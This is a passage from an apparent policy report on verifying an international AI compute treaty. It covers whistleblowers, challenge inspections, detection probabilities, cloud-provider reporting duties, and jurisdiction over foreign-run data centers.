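Sales records should work best for chips that cross a border, because the seller's government can then check the records independently. Other countries would depend mainly on Chinese companies' own records for Chinese chips installed in China, and on Google's own records for its TPUs installed in the United States.

Interviews could cover researchers, hardware vendors and the technicians who install cooling. Scher and colleagues rate interviews as very useful to a government searching its own territory for all except the smallest clusters, but only somewhat useful to foreign inspectors. One reason may be that someone who knew about a secret state project would be unlikely to mention it in front of an official from their own government. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that a researcher's government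 might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct.

Whistleblowers get the opposite ratings, somewhat useful at home and very useful to other countries, because they can reveal what foreign inspectors could not otherwise learn. The best-known precedent is the Soviet biological weapons program. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recounts that the program stayed secret until defectors exposed it, and that the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections, had failed to detect it. The first important defector came in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect, so a treaty should not depend on informants coming forward quickly.

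The draft by Scher and colleagues would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and their families from retaliation for informing, cancel confidentiality agreements that would silence them, and have the parties offer them asylum. Nuclear safeguards contain no explicit protection of this kind. Scher also suggests rewards, citing the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty would need another source of money, since a government hiding a data center is unlikely to pay a fine. Some governments would object that other countries were paying their citizens to betray them.

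Informants become less likely as sites get smaller, because fewer people know about them. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.2% chance of reporting it in a given year:

500 people: 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

50 people: 1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 10%

Automation may reduce the number further. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project could then manage with few researchers, though it would still need builders, electricians and suppliers.

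A treaty can also make hiding a site a violation in itself. Under the draft, parties may not interfere with each other's satellites and other national technical means, or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. In their database of arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses against interference and seven against concealment, all in bilateral treaties. A country that discovered a concealed cluster could then show a violation without proving what the chips had been computing.

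### Challenge inspections

Suspicion eventually has to lead to a visit. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party demand an inspection of any place in another party's territory, declared or not. FAS's *Article IX*, a copy of the convention's text from the Federation of American Scientists, sets out the procedure:

1. The accusing state sends its request, with the information behind its suspicion, to the OPCW's Director-General and to its Executive Council, a body of member states.
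2. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and begins preparations.
3. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive at its point of entry.
4. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. This takes three-quarters of all its members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part.
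5. The host must give inspectors enough access to establish the facts, but it can protect unrelated secrets.
6. The inspectors report what they found and how well the host cooperated. The council then considers whether there was a violation and whether the accuser abused its right.

The inspection therefore goes ahead unless a large majority objects. The draft by Scher and colleagues cites this procedure as its model but reverses the default, because of the American and Chinese vetoes described earlier. Once the council approved a visit, the host would have 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

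The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, but as of June 2026, according to Scher, no state had ever used its right to a challenge inspection. The United States did not request one in the convention's first years, even though it repeatedly accused Iran of violations. In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, an American-led coalition launched airstrikes on Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead.

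One reason is that states are reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally. A request for an inspection may also reveal how the accuser got its information, and inspectors may find nothing. Milder methods have probably reduced the need for inspections as well. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes how the OPCW dealt with many shortcomings through informal clarification, technical help and deadlines from its council. Trapp, who advised on the negotiations and then worked at the OPCW for 13 years, thinks this worked well until sarin and chlorine were used in Syria's war.

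After that and the chemical weapon attack in the English city of Salisbury, OPCW members became polarized. Trapp stresses that inspectors establish facts, but deciding whether a state broke the convention is a political process. An AI treaty could face the same problem. Inspectors might find 20,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse, and the council might still argue about whether the government had hidden them or forgotten to declare them.

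Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers that would start an inspection without a government having to request it. States already tend to leave challenge inspections to institutions. Chennery and colleagues found that institutions conduct 9 of the 13 kinds of challenge inspection in the Uppsala data, but only 21% of all the verification mechanisms.

Automatic triggers would probably work better for overlooked sites than for hidden ones, because a government that was hiding a site could also falsify its electricity data. Triggers would be more reliable if they used evidence from outside the country, such as another country's chip exports or satellite images. False alarms could also use up the allowed inspections. If a country had 1,000 monitored sites and each had a 5% chance of an innocent anomaly in a year, the anomalies would trigger about 50 inspections, while the draft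 by Scher and colleagues allows 20. A trigger could instead start with a request for an explanation, due within a few days, and lead to an inspection only if the answer was inadequate. Three-quarters of the council could still vote to stop a pointless inspection, as under the chemical rules.

### Combining imperfect methods

No single method has to be very good if several work separately. Suppose that in a year, chip records have a 50% chance of exposing a particular hidden site, informants 30% and satellite images 20%. These numbers are invented. If the methods are independent, the chance that all three miss the site is

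0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28

The chance that at least one finds the facility is therefore 72%. If the chances stay the same each year, the chance that it is found rises to 92% after two years.

Real detection methods are unlikely to be independent, because a government that is careful about one kind of evidence will probably be careful about the others. In the extreme case, satellites and informants would find only sites that the chip records had already exposed, and the combined chance of detection would be 50%.

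A less extreme case is more realistic. Suppose half of all secret projects are careless and half are careful, with these yearly chances of exposure:

| Method | Careless project | Careful project | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Informants | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Satellite images | 35% | 5% | 20% |

The averages are the same as before, but the combined result is worse:

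careless project missed: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.65 ≈ 0.07

careful project missed: 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.68

Averaging the two gives a 37% chance of missing the site, so the chance of finding it within a year is 63% instead of 72%. The chance of finding it within two years is 76% instead of 92%. Later years of searching add less because the projects still hidden after the first year are mostly the careful ones. A long period without discoveries is therefore weaker evidence of compliance than the simple calculation suggests.

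The methods also have to find the site before it starts operating. If they are independent and construction takes 18 months, the chance of finding it before first power is about 85%. For a conversion as quick as Colossus, which took 122 days, the chance falls to 35%.

These chances may still be enough to deter cheating. A government that expected an 85% chance of exposure would have a strong reason not to cheat, if exposure led to serious consequences. In the earlier example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, a 44% chance of detection in each period was enough to keep the first state to the deal, but the 35% chance of detecting a quick conversion would not be.

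### Three inspections or seven

Nobody can calculate how much remaining doubt a treaty should tolerate. The 1963 dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union over whether a complete nuclear test ban should allow three or seven inspections a year illustrates this. Daley explains that seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording.

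If there had been 50 unexplained tremors in a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors had chosen which to visit at random, three inspections would have had a 28% chance of catching at least one test, and seven a 55% chance. Seismology cannot determine whether either chance is high enough. Daley regards both numbers of inspections as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept, at a time when every inspection was also an opportunity for spying.

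Opponents of the ban also pointed out that a nuclear explosion in a large underground cavity sends out a weaker seismic signal. This was a real technical problem, but how much it would have helped a cheater depended on the geology, the cost of construction and other signs the work would leave. Opponents could pick the assumptions most favorable to cheating and argue that any remaining chance of it ruled out a treaty. Supporters could answer that such a test would be difficult and that getting caught would have serious consequences.

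An opponent of an AI treaty could quote Koopmanschap and Barten's finding as proof that the treaty can't be verified, because a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents might exist somewhere. A supporter could reply that such a site would need 100 megawatts, a very large number of chips and hundreds of people who kept quiet. Both would be right about the facts. A government that believes one secret project could lead to human extinction may find even a 5% chance of missing it intolerable, while one that mainly wants warning of its rival's progress might accept a 28% chance.

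Daley suggests that the parties agree on which kinds of cheating to test for, have independent teams repeat the tests, and publish the range of uncertainty. A panel that both sides trust could handle the sensitive parts, so that cheats could not use the results as a guide. He points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI negotiators would need answers much sooner, and the tests would have to be repeated as chips and algorithms improved.

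## Who owes what in a shared cloud data center

A developer might exceed a training limit without a secret building by renting chips at declared sites, where inspectors have already counted every machine, and misreporting what it uses them for. To prevent this, someone has to know who is using the chips, and at many large sites the user is not the company that owns them.

### Six layers at one site

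OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene has an estimated 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, second only to Colossus 2 among known sites. Epoch AI lists Oracle as its owner, but OpenAI uses the chips. Amazon owns New Carlisle, the third largest site by computing capacity, but the site serves Anthropic. Other companies may also be involved, so such a site can have up to six layers.

| Layer | At a site like Abilene | What it can see |
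|---|---|---|
| Landlord | A property developer, if the chip owner leases the buildings | Floor space, and the power each leaseholder uses |
| Power supplier | A utility or an on-site plant | Electricity delivered to the site |
| Chip owner | Oracle | Number, type and serial numbers of the chips |
| Cloud provider | Oracle | Accounts, payments, chip-hours and network traffic |
| Tenant | OpenAI | Code, data and the purpose of each job |
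| Tenant's customers | People and companies that use OpenAI's models | Their own questions and the answers |

Cloud providers know a good deal about their customers, though they usually cannot inspect a customer's code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024), which drew on privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers, reports that providers already record each customer's name, payment details and internet addresses, as well as which machines it rents and for how long. Providers also track power use and traffic between machines, and some track how busy each chip is. Even a customer that gives a fake name can hardly change its recorded chip-hours, because the provider counts them.

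The usage records can still give a fair idea of a job's purpose. In early 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic among the chips and little to or from the internet. In one study they cite, software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs at MIT could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. But researchers in this field mostly studied jobs they ran themselves, and real customers' work would be more varied. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

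### Dividing the duties

It makes sense to ask each company for what it already knows. The operator would declare the site and its chips. The cloud provider would identify its large customers and keep records of their use. The tenant would declare the purpose of each large job. All three would report to the national government, which is the party to the treaty.

The word "operator" needs a precise definition because one company may run a data center while another provides cloud services there. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) counts either company as an operator. Even so, the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the 775 data center projects they studied outside the United States. A treaty could require the chip owner, which has the serial numbers, to declare the chips, and make the landlord responsible if no chip owner comes forward.

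The declaration for a single leased hall can be checked against the landlord's power readings, just as the declaration for a whole site can be checked against utility records.

Tenants sometimes rent their chips on to others, so the duty to identify customers has to apply to them too. Anyone who resells computing time would count as a provider, but a company that only offers finished models over the internet would not, because its customers can't run their own software on the chips.

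Heim and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for domestic regulation. They give cloud providers four roles: protecting customers' models, keeping records, verifying what customers declare, and enforcing the rules by limiting access. A provider could refuse to supply computing power for a large training run until the customer proved it had notified the government. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, point out that a company selling chips cannot directly control where they go next, whereas a cloud provider can keep restricting access.

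A provider's first check on a customer is simple arithmetic, because the size and length of a rental limit how much computation is possible.

Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the American reporting threshold at the time, would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of their rated speed. At the 16-bit speed used here, that is too many:

60,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.34 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

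About 38,000 chips would be enough to cross the threshold, so a provider that looked only at customers with 60,000 or more would miss some who could cross it.

The arrangement also depends on the provider being independent of the tenant. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that it weakens when a developer runs its own data centers, as Google does, or has close financial ties to its provider, as Anthropic has with Amazon. Both sides then gain from fast progress, which gives them a reason to misreport together. For developers with their own data centers, the researchers suggest whistleblower programs or direct inspections. This limitation is serious because four of the five sites with the most computing capacity on Epoch AI's list belong to companies that develop AI models. Checks by cloud providers are probably most useful for smaller developers, which rent from companies they have no other ties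 to.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* covers the harder case in which a government is behind the violation and could presumably order a provider to lie. Data centers would keep a register of what their chips did, and inspectors would rerun some of the jobs in a data center that both sides trust, which would be difficult to arrange. The inspected data center would then have to show that its unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. This works better for high compute limits than for low ones. If inspectors confirmed 90% of a year's work on 10,000 H100s running at half their rated speed, the other 10% would still allow a run of about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is well below a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP but 16 times the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose.

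### Customer identification in law

Banks have to verify who their customers are, and the US government has tried to extend this duty to cloud computing. In January 2021, President Trump signed an executive order calling for rules that would require cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The order was aimed at hackers who rented American servers and moved on before anyone could trace them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 29, 2024) proposed a rule to carry out both orders.

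| Duty of the provider | Trigger | Size threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Collect identifying information | Anyone applies for an account, even a free trial | None |
| Verify identity | The customer or one of its beneficial owners is foreign | None |
| Report a training run | The provider knows that a foreign customer could use its service to train a large AI model that might aid cyberattacks | Technical conditions that the department would set later |

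The information included names, addresses, means of payment, telephone numbers and internet addresses. A beneficial owner was anyone who had substantial control over the customer or owned at least 25% of it. "Knowledge" included being aware that something was highly probable, so a provider could not escape the duty by deliberately avoiding the facts. The proposed text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), would have required providers to keep records of foreign customers for at least two years after an account was closed or last used.

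For a treaty, this proposal was both too broad and too narrow. It covered a foreigner renting one small server for a website, but an American company could have trained a model of any size without its provider having to verify or report anything. A treaty would need to cover only large customers, whatever their nationality.

The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers* ends on April 29, 2024, when public comments on the proposed rule closed, and no final rule seems to have followed. The AI reporting duty lost its legal basis when Trump revoked Biden's order. The identity checks are based on an earlier Trump order, so his administration could presumably still revive them.

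Congress has since focused on who may rent chips at all. As of July 2026, US export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but generally not their remote use, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clear authority to require licenses for remote use and let it decide which chips, customers and uses to cover. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and it was awaiting a Senate vote at the end of July. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

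*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a second bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department. Neither bill appears to require regular usage records for every large customer or a statement of purpose from the tenant, the two things a treaty would need most.

### One tenant, three providers

Suppose a company rents 8,000 H100s from each of three providers for 100 days. The treaty requires notice of any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and providers must identify customers that rent more than 1,000 H100-equivalents. If the chips reach half their rated speed, the most the company can compute with one provider is

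8,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.5 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Each provider therefore sees a customer that can reach only a third of the limit. Using all three providers, the company can reach 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just over the limit.

The company could train one model at all three sites at once, using the methods for slow links described earlier. It could also rent from the providers one after another. After 100 days with the first, it would save the unfinished model as a file, move the file to the second provider and continue there. This would take 300 days instead of 100, but it would need no special training method.

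| Record | What it reveals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Each operator's site declaration | All the chips at that site, with serial numbers | Who rents them |
| Each provider's customer record | The tenant's identity, 8,000 chips, 19.2 million chip-hours, at most 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | The other two rentals, and the tenant's code |
| Each of the tenant's statements | The stated purpose, such as training a medium-sized model | Whether the statement is true |
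| A central body's combined record | 24,000 chips, 57.6 million chip-hours, at most 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Whether the three jobs were parts of one run |

If the company told each provider that it was training a separate medium-sized model, no provider could disprove the claim from its own records. Only a body that received all three providers' records could add them up.

Such a body could then look at network traffic, since providers meter the data entering and leaving their clusters. Training at three sites at once would produce regular exchanges among them. If the sites trained in turns, a large file would leave one provider shortly before a file of the same size reached the next.

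The combined figure is only an upper limit, because the company may have trained three models rather than one. The central body would ask the company to account for its chip-hours. If inspectors confirmed that a tenth of them had gone to something else, the rest would fall short of 10²⁶ FLOP.

The company could make the match harder by renting through three subsidiaries, because providers would have to find out who owned each subsidiary. Under the American definition, five partners with 20% each would all fall below the ownership test, leaving only the vaguer test of substantial control. A shared bank account or internet address might reveal the connection, but only to someone who could compare the three providers' records.

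How easily a company can avoid being identified by splitting a run among providers depends largely on how many chips a customer must use before its provider has to identify it. If the threshold were 10,000 chips, none of the three providers would have to report the company. If it were 1,000, a company would need at least seven providers to stay below it, because finishing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year would take about 6,400 H100s.

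Heim and colleagues expected splitting a run among providers to be impractical, because each new generation of models needs about ten times as much computation as the last. If the threshold were just above current models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep the computation at each one below it. This is a good argument about developers who want to go far beyond the limit, but the company in the example exceeded it by only 3%. As algorithms improve, a run just over the limit will produce a more capable model every year.

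### Privacy, trade secrets and false statements

Cloud companies objected strongly to the American proposal. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, complained that providers would have to collect data on every customer. It also complained that they would face fines and criminal penalties with no safe harbor (legal protection for companies that made an honest effort to comply).

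A treaty could avoid most of the privacy problem by exempting small customers. Few customers rent as many as 1,000 AI chips, and nearly all of those are presumably companies or public institutions. Heim and colleagues note that strict privacy laws such as the EU's protect individuals' data but place fewer limits on data about companies.

Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that the US Constitution probably allows the government to require reports of routine figures such as computing power used and training time. But forcing a provider to decrypt customer data could be an unconstitutional search, Lu argues, and forcing it to write decryption tools would probably be compelled speech. Amazon and Microsoft let customers keep their own encryption keys, so the companies may be unable to read the data anyway. Lu also criticizes the proposed rule for requiring reports based on a model's potential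 capabilities without explaining how to determine them. The division of duties suggested above largely avoids these problems, because the provider reports figures it already keeps for billing and only the tenant has to describe the work.

Usage figures can still be commercially sensitive. A rival that learned of the 24,000 chips might guess when the company's next model would appear. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent chips to developers whose models compete with their own, so those tenants may not want to share their plans with the provider. A tenant could instead send its full statement to the government and show the provider only a receipt and a broad category, such as "training" or "inference." The provider could then check the category against its records without learning anything more.

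Governments could misuse the information too. Heim and colleagues mention China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires companies to assist with intelligence work if directed, and American surveillance orders that gave the government access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022. To limit this danger, national authorities could keep the tenants' names and send the treaty's technical body only chip-hours and a code for each owner. The body would ask for a name only if the total for one code passed the limit. This would have flagged the company in the example if all three of its rentals had the same code.

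Special hardware may eventually let tenants prove some facts about a job while keeping the rest secret. NVIDIA's H100 already has a "trusted execution environment," a protected mode that can shield code and data even from the cloud provider. But Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had fully tested such proofs in commercial use. The proofs would also depend on the same chip security that experts doubt is reliable for location checks.

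The remaining question is who should be liable if a tenant lies. If providers were responsible for every false statement, they would probably demand to see customers' code or refuse to serve developers they didn't know well, but if they were never responsible, they would have little reason to check what tenants told them. The "knowledge" standard in the American proposal is a sensible compromise, especially if a treaty adds the safe harbor the industry wanted, which would protect providers that kept accurate records and reported obvious contradictions. Suppose a tenant claimed that its 8,000 chips were answering users' questions, but they ran at a constant rate for 100 days with almost no internet traffic. A provider that kept quiet about this would be liable.

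A provider should normally ask the customer for an explanation before reporting a contradiction or cutting off access. If software with a 5% error rate checked 200 honest customers, it would wrongly flag about ten of them.

Other countries would also want to know whether the host government was involved. A treaty could treat a tenant's lie as the company's offense if the host state stopped the run, corrected its records and punished the company within a fixed time. If the host state did nothing, the violation would count as the state's own. This rule would be harder to apply when the tenant and the chip owner are based in other countries, where the host state may have little power over them.

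## Facilities that one country's company runs in another country

A data center's host state controls the land, the grid connection and the airport where inspectors would arrive. But when a foreign company runs the site, the company's managers and many of its records are abroad, and its home government can compel it to produce them more easily than the host can. A treaty therefore has to specify what each government must declare.

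### Two kinds of jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to make and enforce rules. Under the territorial principle, a state has authority over what happens on its territory. Under the nationality principle, it also has authority over its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates are therefore subject to Emirati law because they are located there, and Amazon also has to obey American law when running them because it is an American company.

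Richardson and colleagues note that the territorial principle can also cover conduct abroad that substantially affects a country. This would be a poor basis for deciding who declares a data center, because almost every government could say that a dangerous model would affect it.

Even when a country has a legal claim over a facility abroad, its control depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments. The United States could order Amazon to report every chip it has in the Emirates and fine the company at home if it refused, but could not send inspectors into its data centers there without Emirati permission.

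Jurisdiction is more complicated when a company rents its chips. Suppose a Chinese company rents chips in a Malaysian company's data center near Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia has jurisdiction over the building and its owner, and China only over the tenant. If a treaty required the owner's state to declare the chips, China would not have to report them, even though a Chinese company decides what runs on them.

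A rule based on nationality would mostly add reports from US companies. Among the data center projects outside the United States that Richardson and colleagues studied, US companies operated 48% by investment value, and 56% of those described as being for AI. Chinese companies operated 5% of the total value, probably an underestimate because China publishes little. The researchers could not identify an operator for another 36%. Their data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest project in the Gulf was announced.

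### The main overseas projects

The Emirati and US governments announced the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi during President Trump's visit in 2025. G42, an AI company controlled by the Emirati national security adviser, leads the project with American partners. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported in September that officials were likely to replace the single 26-square-kilometer campus with a network of sites across the country. They were considering putting some sites underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

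EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported in late October that the first 200 megawatts were still due in 2026. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain is also continuing with its plans despite the war with Iran, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) describes a large Chinese expansion in Southeast Asia but does not give the size of individual projects.

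| Project | Size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE (G42, OpenAI, Oracle and others) | 1 gigawatt, $30 billion | Under construction, with the first 200 megawatts due this year |
| UAE-US AI Campus, including Stargate UAE | 5 gigawatts | Later phases likely to move to several sites |
| Amazon in the UAE and Bahrain | At least three data centers | Damaged by Iranian attacks in March; cloud services still disrupted in September |
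| Humain in Saudi Arabia, with foreign partners | More than 6 gigawatts | Planned; Humain is seeking an initial $2.5 billion |
| Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in Southeast Asia | Billions of dollars | Expanding |

If Stargate UAE gets as much computing from each megawatt as OpenAI's site in Abilene, its first 200 megawatts will support about 250,000 H100-equivalents. The full 5 gigawatts would support about 6.2 million. Both figures assume that all the power goes to computing equipment.

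The war could make these sites harder to inspect. Tunnels hide the floor area and much of the construction from satellites, although the sites must still release their heat outside. Hosts may also want to keep the coordinates of new sites secret. This did not work for Stargate UAE. Its location near Al Dhafra Air Base was not publicly known, but in April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map purportedly showing the site.

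### The chemical treaty's wording

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state's duties cover chemical weapons and weapons plants that it "owns or possesses", or that are in any place under its "jurisdiction or control". The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that the phrase "jurisdiction or control" is applied to places because negotiators could not agree whether a state "controls" a chemical agent if a company it partly owns develops the agent in another country. It was easier to agree on which places a state controls.

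Under this formula, places under a state's jurisdiction include its own territory, and places under its control include its military bases abroad. The convention's duties to regulate the chemical industry apply in the same places, according to *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from the treaty verification nonprofit VERTIC. If an AI treaty copied the wording, the Emirates would declare Amazon's commercial data centers on its territory. The United States would declare any American military cluster at Al Dhafra, even though the base is in the Emirates.

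The ownership question that the negotiators avoided would come up often with AI. For example, if Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, bought chips in another country, the two governments could argue about whether Saudi Arabia "owns" them. An AI treaty could settle this by counting a company's chips as the state's if the state owns more than a set percentage of the company.

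The Chemical Weapons Convention also divides duties when inspectors visit one party's facility on another party's territory. The first party must meet the inspection duties, and the host must help inspectors reach the facility and do their job. Both receive notice of the inspection at the same time. Both can reject individual inspectors, but only before they receive notice of a particular visit, and both may send escorts. These rules would suit a foreign military cluster, but a commercial data center needs a rule about who declares it.

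### Three possible rules

The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves open which country must declare a cluster that a foreign company runs. It requires each party to declare the clusters "within their jurisdiction", but its list of definitions doesn't include jurisdiction. The United States and the United Arab Emirates could both declare an American company's cluster in Abu Dhabi, or each could leave it to the other.

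| Who declares | American-owned site in the UAE | Malaysian-owned site with a Chinese tenant | Main gap | Double counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host | UAE | Malaysia | Hosts outside the treaty | None |
| The owner's state | United States | Malaysia | Unknown owners, and owners based outside the treaty | Possible for joint ventures |
| Both, with matching | UAE and United States | Malaysia only, unless the treaty also covers tenants | Errors that both reports share | Every foreign-owned chip, until someone matches the reports |

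The simplest rule is that the host country declares the facility, since a building stands in only one country and inspectors need that country's permission anyway. But a small host country may not have officials who can check a list of 250,000 chips, and no single host can add up the chips that a company has in several countries.

The rule would also give companies a reason to move, because delays are expensive. If joining the treaty slowed construction in one country, developers might build in a neighboring country that had not joined.

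If the treaty required the owner's home state to declare a facility, a company could not avoid reporting its chips by putting them in another country. It could avoid reporting only by moving its headquarters or selling the chips to a company based elsewhere. However, the owner can be hard to identify. In a joint venture such as Stargate UAE, several governments might report the same chips, or none might.

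Under the third rule, the host state would report all covered clusters on its territory, and the owner's state would report the chips its companies own abroad. The treaty's technical body would then match the two lists by serial number.

Suppose Malaysia declares a building with 10,000 chips, of which 1,000 belong to a Malaysian company. The United States reports 5,000 American-owned chips there, and China reports 3,600 Chinese-owned ones. That leaves

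10,000 − 1,000 − 5,000 − 3,600 = 400 chips without a known owner.

The technical body could use the serial numbers to identify which 400 chips to ask about. If it added the three reports together without matching them, it would count 18,600 chips in a building with 10,000. The same mistake at the planned Emirati campus could add as many as 6.2 million nonexistent H100-equivalents to the count. Overcounting would matter most if the treaty limited each country's total or based the number of inspections on it.

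Matching the two governments' reports works only if the governments have separate evidence. If both copy the company's own list, their reports will agree even when the list is wrong. The host country should therefore use customs records and the landlord's power readings, while the company's home country uses the company's purchase records and accounts.

Shared buildings like the one in the example are common. In "colocation", several companies lease space for servers in one data center. Shah and Feldman say colocation accounts for about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, and that American and Chinese companies sometimes share a building without knowing it. They worry that a tenant could spy on its neighbors or tamper with their machines. An inspector would need similar access, so an American company might object to a Chinese inspector who had come to count only Chinese chips. Keeping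 each company's chips in a separate locked room would help.

Double reporting seems the best of the three rules, provided that neither government can use the other's failure to report as an excuse. The chemical weapons treaty sets a precedent with its rules on weapons that one party abandoned in another's territory. Each state has a full legal duty to destroy them, but the state that left them must provide the money and technical help. An AI treaty could likewise hold both governments responsible for accurate reports and ask the owner's state to help a small host state with the technical work.

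### Hosts outside the treaty

If the host has not joined the treaty, it has no duty to declare anything or to admit inspectors. In that case, the chemical treaty requires the party whose facility it is to take "all necessary measures" to secure access, including persuading the host to accept the inspectors. If that party cannot secure access, it must show that it took those measures.

Requiring the home government only to ask the host to admit inspectors would be too weak for a large AI cluster, because the company could continue training while its government wrote letters. A better rule would bar companies from treaty countries from running covered clusters in countries that won't admit inspectors. The home government could enforce this under the nationality principle by fining the company or ordering it to shut the site down.

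The draft by Scher and colleagues goes further and would deny countries outside the agreement any AI chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. Parties could enforce this for new chips by refusing to sell them, but chips already in those countries would remain there. If a local company owned those chips, no party would have jurisdiction over it based on nationality, and the parties would have to rely on sanctions, intelligence or an offer to let the country join.

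### Tenants in a third country

A tenant can use a data center without an office, employees or chips of its own in the host country. G42's chief executive has said the Emirates could export AI services, so data centers there may have many such tenants. Suppose an Indian developer rents chips in Abu Dhabi from an American cloud provider. The Emirates and the United States can still declare the chips, but only India has jurisdiction over the developer based on nationality.

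The draft requires each party to report training runs above 10²² FLOP by "any entity within its jurisdiction", which leaves a gap when several countries are involved. If an Indian developer trains a model on a US company's machines in the Emirates, each country could argue that it doesn't have to report the run. The Emirates could point to the developer's nationality, India could point to the chips' location, and the United States could say that its company only supplied the machines.

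A treaty could make the host country responsible for reporting a tenant's computing run, since the host can stop the machines, and make the tenant's home country responsible for checking the tenant's account of the run. The cloud provider would send its usage records to both countries. If the tenant's country had not joined the treaty, the provider could require a large tenant to accept audits by contract. The provider could then cut the tenant off, but it could not question the tenant's staff in their home country.

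### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data center, or part of one, that holds another state's data and therefore gets special legal protection from the host country. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on one in 2017 so that Estonia could keep backups of important government data in Luxembourg. The protection resembles that of an ordinary embassy, which the host's police may not enter without permission.

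Backups need few AI chips, but a government could ask for the same protection for a large cluster. If both states belonged to the AI treaty, the guest state could declare the cluster and admit inspectors, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires when one party has a facility on another's territory. The host state would still know the site's location and power supply, so it could file a matching report.

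A guest state outside the treaty would be a bigger problem. Under the chemical treaty, if a non-party has jurisdiction or control over a place on a party's territory, the host must take all necessary measures to get inspectors in. If it can't, it again only has to show that it tried.

An AI treaty could prevent most such cases by forbidding hosts to grant special status to a covered cluster unless the agreement with the guest state guarantees inspectors access. The host has leverage before construction, when the guest still needs land, electricity and permission to import chips. By the time the site is running, the host may already have promised not to interfere. The two states would therefore need to amend any existing agreement before anyone installed a covered cluster under it.

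Real embassies would remain a small gap because the host country could not search them without the guest state's permission. Three servers, enough to exceed the draft's threshold, would fit in an embassy basement.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has said several times that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. The IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, mainly because Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan also has data centers to declare. Richardson and colleagues list it among places with more than $10 billion in existing or planned projects for which they found no American or Chinese operator.

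The nuclear arrangement shows that inspectors can work in Taiwan even though its legal status is unresolved. Taiwan could send its register directly to the treaty's technical body under a separate agreement. Taiwan would almost certainly object if China filed the register instead, and China would probably object if Taiwan signed the treaty as a state.

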